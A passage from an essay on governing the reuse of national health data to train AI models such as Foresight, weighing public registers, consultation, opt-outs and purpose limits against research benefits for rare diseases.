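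A public register of uses costs little, but it needs to be complete. It should list every dataset, every model and every new use of a model, because the first entry for Foresight's data was a line about Covid research. The government should also publish the criteria it used to select a corpus's content and the sources that failed them. Secrecy is sometimes justified, as with hazardous documents, but a government that hides its political filters probably has a bad reason for doing so.

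Public consultation can reveal what people object to before they start withdrawing. Tennison (2025), in *What is a fair exchange for access to public data?*, describes worries about insurers and employers getting hold of personal data, unethical research, and companies making excessive profits. She suggests that companies could pay through royalties, shares or a levy instead of a fee, because charging for access might tempt a government to relax its safeguards. No form of payment would have satisfied someone who objected to Foresight because of the Covid promise, which concerned the purpose of the data's use.

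People can sometimes leave a system they distrust. A health minister told MPs that mistrust of Palantir, an American company that supplies software to the NHS, was driving people to opt out of sharing their data. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports about 60,000 more opt-outs in four months, which is only 0.1% of 57 million people. But those who opt out are unlikely to be a random sample, and if one community has more reason than others to fear the government, a model trained on the data will learn less about that community's illnesses.

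### What strict limits would waste

Many researchers think purpose limits already do more harm than good. Cathie Sudlow, then a senior scientist at Health Data Research UK and later a co-author of the Foresight preprint, told a parliamentary committee that several improvements in data access made during the pandemic had since been withdrawn "despite clear demonstrations of benefit". She argued that similar access could help at least as much with heart disease, cancer and dementia. The data have already been collected, and the patients who would benefit from their reuse are often the people they describe.

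Whole-population data are especially valuable for rare conditions. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 has about 570 patients among 57 million people, but a study that recruited 1% of the population would include about six of them. If each new study needed everyone's consent, researchers would probably never study some diseases properly. medConfidential replies that an emergency justified the original rules, and that heart disease, however serious, is not an emergency of that kind. Although Sudlow has the better argument about the potential benefit, medConfidential is more persuasive about how to get it, because the government can ask Parliament and the public before using Covid data for cancer research.

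The statistical wall would also be too strict for many models, even if everyone agreed on the purpose. It forbids decisions about individuals, so a doctor couldn't use a model to warn a patient about a likely heart attack, and an official couldn't use linked records to find families who need help with their energy bills. One passage of Title 13 suggests a narrower rule. It bars using certain information "to the detriment" of the people it concerns. A government could allow uses of a model that help the people whose records trained it, and forbid its use for investigations, penalties or refusals of benefits.

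That line would be hard to draw in some cases. A model that predicts which children are at risk of neglect may protect a child and also lead to the parents losing custody. A list of families who can't pay their energy bills is as useful to a debt collector as to a welfare office. The law would probably have to name the permitted uses one by one, and officials would need to return to Parliament to add another.
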